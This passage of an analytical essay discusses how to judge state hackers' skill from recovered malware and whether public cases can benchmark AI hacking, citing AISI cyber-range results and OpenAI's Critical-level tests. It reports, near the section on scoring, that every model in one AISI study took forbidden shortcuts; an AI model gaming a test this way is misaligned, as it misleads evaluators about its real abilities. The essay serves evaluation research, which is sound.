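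Rival researchers correct each other best once they have the same files. Google published the download links for Coruna, and by 26 March Kaspersky had used them to connect the kit to Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky could make the connection because it had the older exploit and because, by luck, criminals had left the links working.

Antiy's reply on fast16 was less successful, and shows that a rival with reason to question a report's motives may still repeat its technical mistakes. Antiy quickly spotted that SentinelLABS had exaggerated the gap between fast16 and Stuxnet. But it took much of its technical account from the SentinelLABS report, including the claim that PKPM and MOHID were targets, which SentinelLABS later withdrew. Antiy theorised from those targets that the attackers wanted to undermine civil engineering and water management as well as nuclear research. It also wrote that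 the changes to the results were tiny, often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit. Symantec later found reductions that could reach 90 per cent or more.

Rivalry did even less to bring Regin to light. Kaspersky, a Russian company, had no obvious reason to protect a tool that most experts consider British, but it first reported publicly on Regin a day after Symantec did and more than two years after learning of it. Companies in at least four countries knew something about the malware, and all of them waited to publish. Competition gives a firm a reason to publish first, but also a reason to withhold a finding until it is complete or to keep a customer's confidence.

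A rival may not have seen the tool at all. In its review of 2018, 360 Threat Intelligence Center named seven known groups that were still attacking targets in China. Researchers do not generally attribute any of them to the United States. The United States was surely spying on China that year, and 360 had as good a view of Chinese computers as any company and every reason to report what it found. But its examples of American hacking came from two leaks, the Shadow Brokers' files and the CIA documents on WikiLeaks, and from the Russian firm Kaspersky, which had exposed a campaign called Slingshot.

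## Can skill and effort be measured from recovered code?

After analysts work out what a tool does, they usually judge the people who made it, most often calling them "sophisticated". Kaspersky used the word for the Equation Group in February 2015. That August, the British telephone company TalkTalk used it for whoever had broken into its mobile sales site. TalkTalk disclosed another breach in October, and police investigating the break-ins arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

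Ben Buchanan, who co-wrote *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, compares the two cases in *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017). He thinks the word "sophisticated", which people apply to both, no longer means much, and he tries to replace it with criteria that analysts can check.

### What "sophisticated" might mean

Attackers' skill is hard to measure partly because almost everyone involved gains from exaggerating it. A company that has lost its customers' data would rather praise the intruder than admit that it skipped basic precautions, and its insurance claim looks better if nobody could have prevented the loss. A security firm gets more publicity when the attacker seems formidable. TalkTalk's intruders used SQL injection, an old trick in which the attacker slips database commands into a website's input. Basic security measures block it, and the British regulator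 gave TalkTalk the largest fine it had issued until then.

Buchanan takes six technical criteria from David Aitel, a former NSA operator: where operators get their tools, how they use them, how the tools communicate, how thoroughly the operators test, how well the tools survive attempts to remove them, and how well the operators keep one operation from exposing another. A program that disappears when the owner reinstalls Windows scores low on survival, for example, while code hidden in the machine's firmware scores high. Buchanan adds three criteria for the operation as a whole: how fast the operators work, how many mistakes they make, and how ambitious the mission is.

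This is more useful than a single adjective because one group can do well on some criteria and badly on others. The Equation Group ranks near the top for survival because of its hard-drive module, but lower for keeping operations separate because its tools shared encryption code. The operators of Project Sauron, a spying toolkit that Kaspersky and Symantec exposed in 2016, used different servers and techniques for each target and went at least five years without public detection.

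But the criteria have no units and no rule for combining them. They also depend on the analyst knowing what is difficult. Buchanan supports his rating of the hard-drive module with a Kaspersky researcher's remark that nobody had seen such persistence before, yet two public projects had taken control of drive firmware in 2013. Investigators cannot judge some criteria, such as speed and mistakes, from the file alone, and need logs from the victim's network. They used such logs to determine that the people who attacked the Sands casino company in 2014 understood its network poorly, which limited how far their data-wiping code spread.

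A low rating may mean very little, because operators have good reason to use the simplest tool that will do the job, a practice Buchanan calls "conservation of sophistication". Simple public tools cost less, make attribution harder and keep the better tools out of investigators' hands. Researchers believed that the Equation Group had used its hard-drive module only five times. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. A recovered tool therefore gives only a lower bound on what its makers could do, and that bound is of little use when the tool is crude.

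Sophistication is therefore a poor test of whether a state was responsible, as Guitton and Korzak (2013) warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*. People still use it as one. *Honing Cyber Attribution* takes the sophistication of the attacks behind the 2016 theft of e-mails from the Democratic National Committee as a sign of foreign intelligence involvement. That conclusion was right, but when American prosecutors charged Russian military officers in 2018, they described heavy use of phishing e-mails, which ordinary criminals also send every day.

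Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, suggests looking instead at the size and organisational strength an operation would need. This seems to me a better test, since running 50 intrusions at once takes a staff even if each one is easy. But an analyst has to see the whole operation to apply this test, and often has only one file.

### Which parts of an organisation leave traces

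*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) divides a state's capability into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. Smeets was writing about military cyber commands, which more than 40 states have publicly set up. The last two columns of the table apply his categories to the cases where analysts had little more than the malware.

| Part of the capability | What a sample can show | What it leaves out |
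|---|---|---|
| People | Names left in files, coding habits, signs of separate teams | Headcount, and everyone who wrote no code |
| Exploits | The ones in that tool | The ones in reserve, and who found them |
| Toolset | What the recovered tools do | Tools nobody has caught |
| Infrastructure | Addresses of command servers | Test sites and databases of targets |
| Organisational structure | Code or servers shared between projects | Who chose the target and approved the attack |

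Smeets considers people the most important part, and most of the people he lists would never appear in a debug path. Besides developers and testers, a cyber command needs linguists, specialists in the target country, planners who choose targets, and lawyers. In 2016 US Cyber Command ran Operation Glowing Symphony to disrupt Islamic State's use of the internet. Legal experts helped draw up the operation's mission checklist, authorisation process and plan for notifying others. An analyst could not have guessed how long that work took, even with every file from the operation.

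Investigators can find more evidence of infrastructure, but only of the servers and domains that operators use during an attack. Smeets distinguishes these from the infrastructure that operators build beforehand. Many groups can afford the first kind. He reports that Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent over $95,000 on it to target people involved in the 2016 American election. The second kind includes replica networks for training and testing, and databases of possible targets. The British agency GCHQ, for example, kept a record of computers used by the engineers who run other organisations' networks. Malware aimed using such a database may contain no sign of it.

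The effort spent on testing is especially hard to judge from recovered code. Smeets quotes Dan Geer, a computer-security expert, who thinks that knowing what conditions a tool will encounter on the target's machine, and how it should handle them, is harder than finding a flaw to exploit. Code that handles many different conditions suggests that somebody tested it, but researchers can't tell from the code whether that took three people or 300.

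### Three estimates for Stuxnet

Outsiders have tried harder to estimate the effort behind Stuxnet than behind any other state tool. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) give the best-known estimate in *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*. They thought the full development cycle might have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting quality assurance, management and "numerous other individuals". The estimate is part of a scenario that they label as speculation from the worm's technical features. They don't show a calculation, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's guess at the size of the team behind code like this.

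Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg guessed much higher, at ten coders working for two to three years. *The Real Story of Stuxnet*, David Kushner's 2013 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reports this estimate but does not explain it either.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, estimated what the whole affair had cost both sides. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, according to her summary in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017).

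The table converts the first two estimates into hours, at 160 hours a month, and then into money, at an assumed $200 an hour to cover salaries and overheads.

| Estimate | What it covers | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falliere and colleagues | Core developers, one development cycle | 4,800 to 9,600 | $1 million to $2 million |
| Schouwenberg | Coders, up to the final form of the worm | 38,400 to 57,600 | $8 million to $12 million |
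| Slayton | The attackers' whole operation | Not given | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

The higher of the two programming estimates is four to 12 times the lower. If "hundreds of millions" means at least $200 million, Slayton's total is at least 17 times the higher estimate. An hourly rate of $400 would only halve that gap. The estimates cover different work, so they don't contradict each other. If all three are roughly right, programming was a small part of the cost.

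Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, thinks the attackers' main expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running a plant by word of mouth and never put it on a computer, so the attackers could not get it all by hacking. They also needed spies, who are expensive and may get caught. Skilled labour, including nuclear engineers as well as hackers, accounted for most of the cost on both sides.

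Langner had stressed a different expense, that of hiding the attack. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier 2013) quotes his estimate that this took well over half of Stuxnet's development cost. He attributed most of that to the valve attack, which required a test cascade. His estimate agrees with Slayton only if "development" excludes the spying, and it can't be checked because he gives no total. If he is right, an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could have damaged the centrifuges for less than half the development cost.

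Slayton describes her figures as retrospective order-of-magnitude estimates, which she made largely to demonstrate the uncertainty. Successful intruders seldom reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. She could not fill the gap from training exercises either. In 2015 she asked an organiser of an annual NSA defence exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He told her that nobody kept count, because dividing the work into separate attempts and recording them would distract the people doing it.

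The attack's benefit to the attackers is about as uncertain as its cost. Slayton estimates that it delayed Iran's programme by less than three months, while Langner estimates two years.

### Was code the scarce ingredient?

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the scarce inputs to Stuxnet were intelligence about the plant and an organisation able to plan, test and deliver the attack, and that these favour states that are already strong. He was arguing against the idea that hacking lets weak states catch up cheaply.

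The public record supports him fairly well on this case. The match between the code and the 15 stages of a cascade shows how much the attackers knew about Natanz, and officials later described the replica centrifuges on which the attackers had tested the worm. Slayton's cost estimate also supports him. But Slayton lists three authors who have used Stuxnet as evidence that attack is easy. One worm can't settle how easy attack is in general, particularly one whose makers wanted to wear out particular machines in secret over several years.

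Langner agrees that developing Stuxnet took the resources of a state, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing. But he denies that anyone would need such resources to attack a less demanding target with the same techniques. Stuxnet required many of them because of what its makers had chosen to do.

### What 9,600 hours would and would not mean

The Symantec figure is the easiest to turn into a yardstick, because it has a headcount and a duration:

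5 developers × 6 months × 160 hours = 4,800 person-hours

10 developers × 6 months × 160 hours = 9,600 person-hours

Falliere and colleagues say that the count excludes testers and managers. It also leaves out the spies who learned how the plant worked, the engineers who built the replica, whoever stole the two signing certificates and whoever carried the early version into Natanz. It covers one development cycle of a project that lasted nearly four and a half years, from the first command servers in November 2005 to the last known variant in April 2010.

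Stuxnet's four zero-days got most of the attention in 2010, but they may have been a small part even of the programming. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a finding by Ablon and Bogart that turning a known flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks on average. At 40 hours a week, four exploits would take 480 hours, or 5 to 10 per cent of the Symantec total. That excludes finding the flaws, which might have taken far longer, although others had already described or used two of the four.

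Counting lines of code gives no better an estimate. Langner counted about 12,000 lines in the payload that attacked the valves. If a programmer finishes between 10 and 50 tested lines in an eight-hour day, the payload alone would take between 1,920 and 9,600 hours, which is too wide a range to distinguish a small team from a large one. Copied code would also take almost no time, while a short passage that depends on knowing how uranium gas behaves could take months.

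Even a reliable total of the hours spent on Stuxnet would not measure the length of a single task. A total of 9,600 hours would be five years' work for one person, but a developer who worked on it for the whole six months put in 960. The work was also easy to divide. The worm's main file has 21 functions that other parts of it can call, and 15 embedded resources. One function infects USB sticks, another checks for an internet connection and a third replaces the Siemens library, and different people could have written them at the same time.

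Dividing the total evenly among the 21 functions gives about 230 to 460 hours each, though the internet check surely took much less. A problem in which every step depends on the one before tests ability differently from a set of separate jobs, even if both add up to 9,600 hours. An AI model's "time horizon" refers to how long single tasks take a skilled person, so it would be a mistake to compare it with Stuxnet's total.

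### RAND's scale of attackers

If hours are too uncertain, analysts can sort attackers into broad classes instead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, covers how to stop people from stealing the files that make up a trained AI model. It defines five levels of operational capacity, each by the people, time and money behind one operation.

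| Level | Kind of operation | People and time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million |
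| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

The scale rates operations, so one agency can usually work at level 4 and move to level 5 when a target is important enough. That fits Buchanan's point about saving the best tools. The scale also covers people who aren't programmers, and its top two levels include state resources such as legal cover and access to communications networks.

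Stuxnet shows how hard it is to place a real case on the scale. Symantec guessed that it took five to ten developers six months, which looks like level 3, alongside organised crime. Slayton's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars would be far over the level 4 budget and so put the same worm at level 5. An analyst with only the code would be tempted to rate Stuxnet by the work visible in it, and could rate it two levels too low.

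The definition of the top level looks to me much more like judgement than a summary of known cases. Nobody has published accounts for an operation with 1,000 staff and a billion dollars, and the round numbers suggest that Nevo and colleagues chose them to mark out categories. That is fine for a planning tool, but it is a weaker basis for claims about what such an operation could break into. They worked out those claims partly by consulting experts. Some experts may know of secret operations, but readers can't check what they know.

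One part of the definition, skills "years ahead" of what is publicly known, can be compared with the public record, and the evidence is mixed. The undocumented chip feature in Operation Triangulation and the NSA's unreported Cisco flaw show that attackers had found this particular feature and flaw first, but not that their general methods were years ahead. The reconstruction of the Flame forgery revealed nothing better than published research.

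### Inventing a technique and reusing it

All these estimates concern the people who did something first. Langner argued in 2013 that their successors' work would be much easier. At the level of the industrial controllers, Stuxnet used legitimate features of Siemens products rather than zero-days or programming errors, and a manufacturer can't quickly patch such features away. For example, it placed its own code at the start of the controller's main program and supplied false sensor readings with a simple write to memory. Discovering these methods took unusual expertise, but copying them takes much less, and Langner expected somebody to build them into point-and-click tools for attackers.

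He also expected the copycats to choose easier targets. Few places resemble Natanz, but power plants, substations and chemical works use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. An attacker willing to accept some failures could try the same method on many of these sites.

Later events support him on reuse. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, that the attack that took down the shipping company Maersk was an effective use of repackaged code after the Shadow Brokers leak. The attackers did not have to find the flaw behind EternalBlue themselves. In December 2016 the Russian group Sandworm cut power in Ukraine with the help of a flaw in Siemens relays that, according to Smeets, was already known.

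However, a packaged tool contains its makers' technique and only the knowledge of the target that they built into it. The valve attack depended on the exact layout of the cascades. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each cascade, which Langner says would have made the attack useless. Anyone repeating it would have had to find out the new layout, and Slayton thinks that sort of intelligence cost the most. Reuse therefore saves an attacker most where targets are alike, and much less at a secret plant with its own workarounds.

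Any measure of skill also needs to specify the date it applies to. Forging a certificate as Flame's makers did took much rarer skill before the release of HashClash than after it.

Judging hackers' skill from recovered code also requires knowing who wrote it, and the code may suggest the wrong group. An analyst who had seen only the criminals' copy of Coruna and judged by the code alone might have ranked the criminals among the best iPhone hackers in the world.

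## Is the public record enough to benchmark AI hacking?

Someone testing an AI model sees much more than an analyst with a recovered file. The tester knows who carried out the attack and can read a log of every command, including the ones that failed. But the log doesn't show how good the attack was. To judge a model that takes over a simulated network in 15 hours, the tester also needs to know how hard the network was to attack and how long skilled people would have taken. State operations are one possible source of that comparison.

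### How testers measure AI hacking now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable server and finds a hidden string of text. The institute wanted something harder, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A program can mark these challenges automatically, but most of them use only Linux and a handful of machines that can all connect to each other, and few include monitoring that an attacker has to avoid. Models were also getting good at them. Before April 2025, none could complete AISI's expert-level challenges. About a year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

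AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

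Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two, because equally good models could easily differ by that much. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that when models had failed there before, they failed on the ordinary computers they had to get through first.

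The latest results are from December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, with stronger security and no route that the designers had planted. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the model's goal is to obtain the password hash of the administrator account in the research section. (On Windows, an attacker can often use the hash in place of the password.) Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is still a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20.

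Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also lists the ways the test was easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection, but nobody monitored it. AISI had switched off a Windows password-protection feature because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones.

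OpenAI runs its own tests to decide how tightly to restrict a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for its Critical level of hacking ability, and a model needs to meet only one:

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end.

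OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September 2026. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had found while working on it. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

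The private testing company Irregular found more evidence for the first condition. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Zero Energy is closer to the second condition, since the models received only the objective. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI thought the models' behaviour there supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

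Anthropic's Mythos Preview faced the same AISI ranges as GPT-5.5, so its results don't depend on the company's own account. None of these tests draws heavily on known state operations:

| Test | What it takes from the public record | Who helped, besides the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | The usual steps of breaking into a company | SpecterOps, a US security firm |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial target, as in Stuxnet | SpecterOps |
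| Zero Energy | Standard company defences | SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| ExploitBench and its newer version | Flaws that others had already disclosed | OpenAI names nobody |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Real products, but flaws nobody had reported | Irregular names nobody |

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British spy agency GCHQ, took part in one of these tests. Its stated job was defensive work, helping to review the security of the simulated network. AISI has not said that GCHQ's own hackers contributed their methods. SpecterOps' sales page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the firm for its expertise in designing and building the ranges.

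### Tasks, surroundings and a definition of "elite"

A benchmark comparing AI with state hackers would need realistic tasks, a realistic environment, a human baseline and a threshold for "elite". The public record is most useful for the tasks. Outside analysts have described hundreds of things that state tools did, often in enough detail for a tester to mark an answer. For instance, a tester could give a model an unfamiliar controller program and a plan of the plant, and ask it what the code would do to the machines. Langner and Symantec had to work this out for Stuxnet, and a wrong answer would be easy to recognise.

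But tasks based on recovered malware would overrepresent programming. An operator who studies a network for weeks and then gets in with a stolen password may leave no malware to analyse. Ghanem makes a similar point about competitions, where organisers leave out much of the patient exploration in a real attack because players find it "incredibly boring". He thinks these steps are probably the ones most worth measuring.

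Scoring also has to account for shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one AISI study took forbidden shortcuts. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. A shortcut would help a real attacker, but in a test it may mean that the model never attempted the skill being tested. Zero Energy partly avoids this because it has no intended route, although the router mistake then became part of what it measured.

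Security firms and network administrators know what company networks look like, often better than spies do, so secrecy is not the main obstacle to building a realistic environment. Ghanem thinks good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The faults in Zero Energy support his view, since they were engineering problems and NCSC staff had helped to review the design.

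The biggest gap is the lack of defenders. Ghanem said in early 2025 that he would probably want to check the ability to avoid monitoring first, but almost two years later Zero Energy still had no security team. The public record could help because it sometimes includes the defenders' side, as when Turla retreated when a victim called in investigators. A range with people or software hunting the attacker could test whether a model notices it has been discovered and what it does next.

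The record is much less useful for defining "elite". OpenAI avoids having to define it by basing its Critical level on what a model can do, without mentioning states, but somebody still has to decide how many systems are "many" and when a strategy is novel. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores models on seven stages of an attack, from scouting to control of the network, and says AI has crossed a "critical threshold", meaning that a model can complete every stage without help. This is important, but a mediocre human hacker can also complete every stage against a weak enough target. Booz Allen, a consultancy with large US government contracts, also calls for faster work on both AI attack and AI defence.

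RAND's five levels mention states, but they sort operations by people, time and money, which are poor measures of AI. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, well within RAND's $1,000 budget for amateurs. That price excludes the cost of training the model, but an attacker who rents the model doesn't pay that either. A scale for AI would have to describe how difficult the target is, and the cases in the public record have no common measure of difficulty.

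### Twenty hours and 9,600 hours

The record is weakest on how long skilled people take. No state has published the hours its staff spent on an operation, and Symantec's guess of 4,800 to 9,600 hours for Stuxnet's core developers is one of the few figures available. It is tempting to set it beside the 20 hours for The Last Ones, but the answer depends on which part of Stuxnet one chooses:

| Part of Stuxnet | Hours | Multiple of 20 hours | Months away at current doubling rate |
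|---|---|---|---|
| One of the main file's 21 functions, if all took equal time | 230 to 460 | 11 to 23 | 15 to 19 |
| One developer's six months | 960 | 48 | 23 |
| All core developers, low estimate | 4,800 | 240 | 33 |
| All core developers, high estimate | 9,600 | 480 | 37 |

The last column uses a finding by METR, a non-profit research group that tracks AI performance on software tasks. Help Net Security reports that METR has seen AI's software-engineering ability double about every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that meant the length of task a model can handle, and if models had just reached 20 hours, the wait in months would be

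4.2 × log₂(hours / 20)

This gives anywhere from 15 months to three years for "a Stuxnet", depending only on how the work is divided. None of these is a useful forecast. The Symantec figure is a rough, partial guess at work that several people did in parallel, so it is weak evidence of how long the hardest single job took. Those hours also included writing and debugging software, whereas The Last Ones involves breaking into a small, weakly defended network. The starting point is also out of date, since models have now solved a harder range.

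AISI's 20-hour figure is also an estimate. Capture-the-flag competitions provide better human data, because hundreds of people may try the same challenge and the organisers record how quickly someone first solves it. Ghanem said AISI was finding people to attempt its private challenges and seeing how far they got. Such figures come from skilled people willing to take part in a test, and there is no obvious way to use their times to work out how long a state team would take.

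Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time was 5 hours and 18 minutes. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, and one unnoticed mistake can undo much of the builders' work, so these figures don't show that the model did five months' work in about five hours.

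### Reason for alarm, but no all-clear

The best argument for relying on public cases is that they give a lower bound on a state's hacking ability, which is enough for a warning even without secret information. Unless the state has lost some of its skill, it can still do hacking tasks as hard as the hardest one in the public evidence, and it may be able to do harder ones. If an AI system can do a task that hard, it can do something that once took a state, and that is worrying however much more the state can do now.

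On one view, a tester starts with a harm that needs preventing and builds a test for it, so it hardly matters whether the best agency in the world could carry out the same attack faster. Ghanem comes close to this view when he explains why AISI commissioned its own challenges. He said the institute had "a better idea of the risks we want to model" than the people running public competitions.

The argument works only if L is hard to reach and the AI reaches it under fair conditions. State tools include both poor and brilliant code, so matching an arbitrary part of the Equation Group's collection would mean little. Repeating a feat, such as Flame's forged certificate, is also easier than doing it first. A match is most worrying when the target is new and current.

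By that standard, the 2026 results give good reason for alarm about some skills and much less about others:

| What a state operation did | Nearest AI result | What the AI test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Triangulation took over iPhones with four zero-days | GPT-6 Astra found new flaws and used them to escape a browser's sandbox, and separately took control of an operating system | Delivery by hidden message, and erasing the traces |
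| Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges in a secret plant | Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts | Spies, test centrifuges and years of secrecy |
| Project Sauron's operators spied for at least five years without public detection | Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Anyone trying to catch them |

AI has come closest to matching state operations in finding and exploiting flaws. The browser attack would be dangerous even if no state had ever done anything similar, so comparing it with Triangulation adds little beyond a reminder that, until recently, very few people could build such an attack. In the other two rows, the AI example lacks most of what made the state operation hard.

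If A is below L, the AI falls short of that state on that task. But once A has passed L, nobody can tell from public cases whether the AI is still behind the state's current practice or has overtaken it. A government that wanted reassurance that its own hackers were still ahead would have to know S.

An AI's failure on a hacking test is weak evidence that it is safe, because results improve quickly. AISI got its better scores on The Last Ones from a newer version of Mythos Preview, without a new model release. It also says that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results on Zero Energy. An AI that can't match an elite state's hackers can still do plenty of harm, since teenagers broke into TalkTalk with an old technique.

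Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called the Zero Energy result a significant step up. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he says the results are no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". Both statements rest on an open test and on what the NCSC knows about how British organisations protect themselves.

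### What would classified access add?

An intelligence agency can look up many things that outsiders can't recover from a file, such as how long its staff worked on an operation, how many attempts failed, which tools it never used and why it chose an easy method over an impressive one. It could therefore place S fairly accurately for its own country. This is the strongest reason to involve agencies, especially for the human baseline and the threshold for "elite", where the public record is weakest.

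Agencies know more about other countries' hacking than outsiders do, but their advantage is limited. Years after the NSA drew up its leaked list of foreign operations, outsiders still could not firmly identify most of them. The list, however, held only a few clues for each operation, enough to recognise an intruder but not to measure its abilities. It may also have missed the most careful rivals altogether. A secret record of a rival's hacking therefore also gives only a lower bound on what the rival can do, though probably a higher one than the public record gives.

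The NCSC's public judgements about rivals show the same uncertainty. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and was in the best position to do so. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* quotes the speech. "Highly likely" comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use to express probability, which they would not need for something they had seen directly. An agency may have better evidence than it can publish, but readers cannot check how much better.

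Agencies have published careful forecasts about AI as well. In January 2024, the NCSC expected the threat over the next two years to come from improvements to existing techniques, with AI helping attackers do reconnaissance and deceive people. In 2025, it wrote that AI would almost certainly continue to make "elements of cyber intrusion operations" more effective up to 2027. These forecasts were reasonable, but anyone who followed the published research could have made them.

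AISI's closeness to an agency didn't help it predict its own results either. Its forecasts of progress proved too low throughout 2026, even though it kept raising them, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy to remain a challenge "for much longer". This suggests that a classified benchmark would not remove the main surprise of the year, which was how fast the models improved. It doesn't refute the case for classified access, because it is evidence about predicting AI, not about knowing what states can do.

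Classified benchmarks are also hard to check. Outsiders corrected Langner on Bushehr and SentinelLABS on fast16's targets because they could look at the same code. If an agency announced whether a model had reached elite level, nobody outside could find a mistake of that sort. The agency might also play down a model that its own hackers wanted to use, or exaggerate the abilities of one when its budget was under discussion.

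As a compromise, agency hackers could attempt an open cyber range and publish only their times. This would give testers a baseline from professionals without exposing tools or targets. The agency could still have its staff hold back to hide their skill, so a published time would show only that they could finish at least that fast. But anyone could check the range, the scoring and the AI's results, and a lower bound on skill from a live team on a current network would be much better than one inferred from malware written in 2007.

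### Solving a case or remembering it

Another drawback of using famous cases in a benchmark is that AI models may have already learned the answers from published analyses. The best-documented cases are the easiest to turn into test questions, but they are also the most likely to be in a model's training data. If a model's answer is that Stuxnet drove the centrifuges at 1410 Hz, it may have derived this from the code or reproduced it from Symantec's dossier.

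*CVE-2010-2568*, a post on the security researcher Matt Suiche's website, shows how hard it can be to tell. Somebody asked Twinkle, an AI agent running on GLM-5.2 with access to leaked Windows 2000 source code, whether the code contained anything related to CVE-2010-2568, the catalogue number of the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited. Twinkle traced the flaw through the code, citing files and line numbers. The model must have done some real work to find the right place in a huge collection of files. But the catalogue number identified the flaw for it, and 16 years of articles explain how that flaw works. The result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have found the flaw without the number.

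Published analyses can also help a model write malware. *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, written for Trend Micro by Flores, Huq and colleagues, found that AI made it easier than ever to produce malicious code from security reports. They called the result "a starting point, not a complete solution", because someone with technical skill still had to finish it. Trend Micro says such reports help defenders more than attackers, but it publishes them and so has a reason to say this. A model that can turn a description into half-working code could look impressive in a test where nobody runs the code.

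A supposed reconstruction of Stuxnet shows how this can mislead people. In early September 2026, an unknown person posted what they claimed was Stuxnet's source code on GitHub. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* presented it as genuine reverse engineering and told readers how to try it on an old version of Windows. A week later, Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, described the code as unverified and untested, and suggested that its author might have combined AI output with decompiled versions of Stuxnet that were already public.

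The code might be accurate, but so far there is little reason to believe it is. It could compile and spread between test machines but still get the centrifuge attack wrong, and most people who try it won't have the Siemens equipment that would reveal the mistake. Even a perfect copy would be poor evidence that an AI could create something like Stuxnet, because whoever wrote the copy would have had the finished worm to work from, plus the explanations that Symantec, Langner and others took about three years to work out.

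The Israeli firm Intezer has shown how to check reconstructed code properly. Its researchers used AI agents to rebuild the source code of TinyTurla-NG, a spying tool that analysts attribute to Turla, then compared the result with the original. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that a comparison program matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two files 92.8 per cent similar. The researchers noted that this was only "a statement about shape", so they also compared what each function did. Others could check the Stuxnet code the same way, since researchers can easily obtain copies of the original worm.

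Intezer's check shows that the copy is faithful, but not how much information the model already had about TinyTurla-NG, which Cisco's researchers had described publicly. This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone measuring how well a model handles unfamiliar malware, though not to someone who just wants the source code.

### Tests without a published answer

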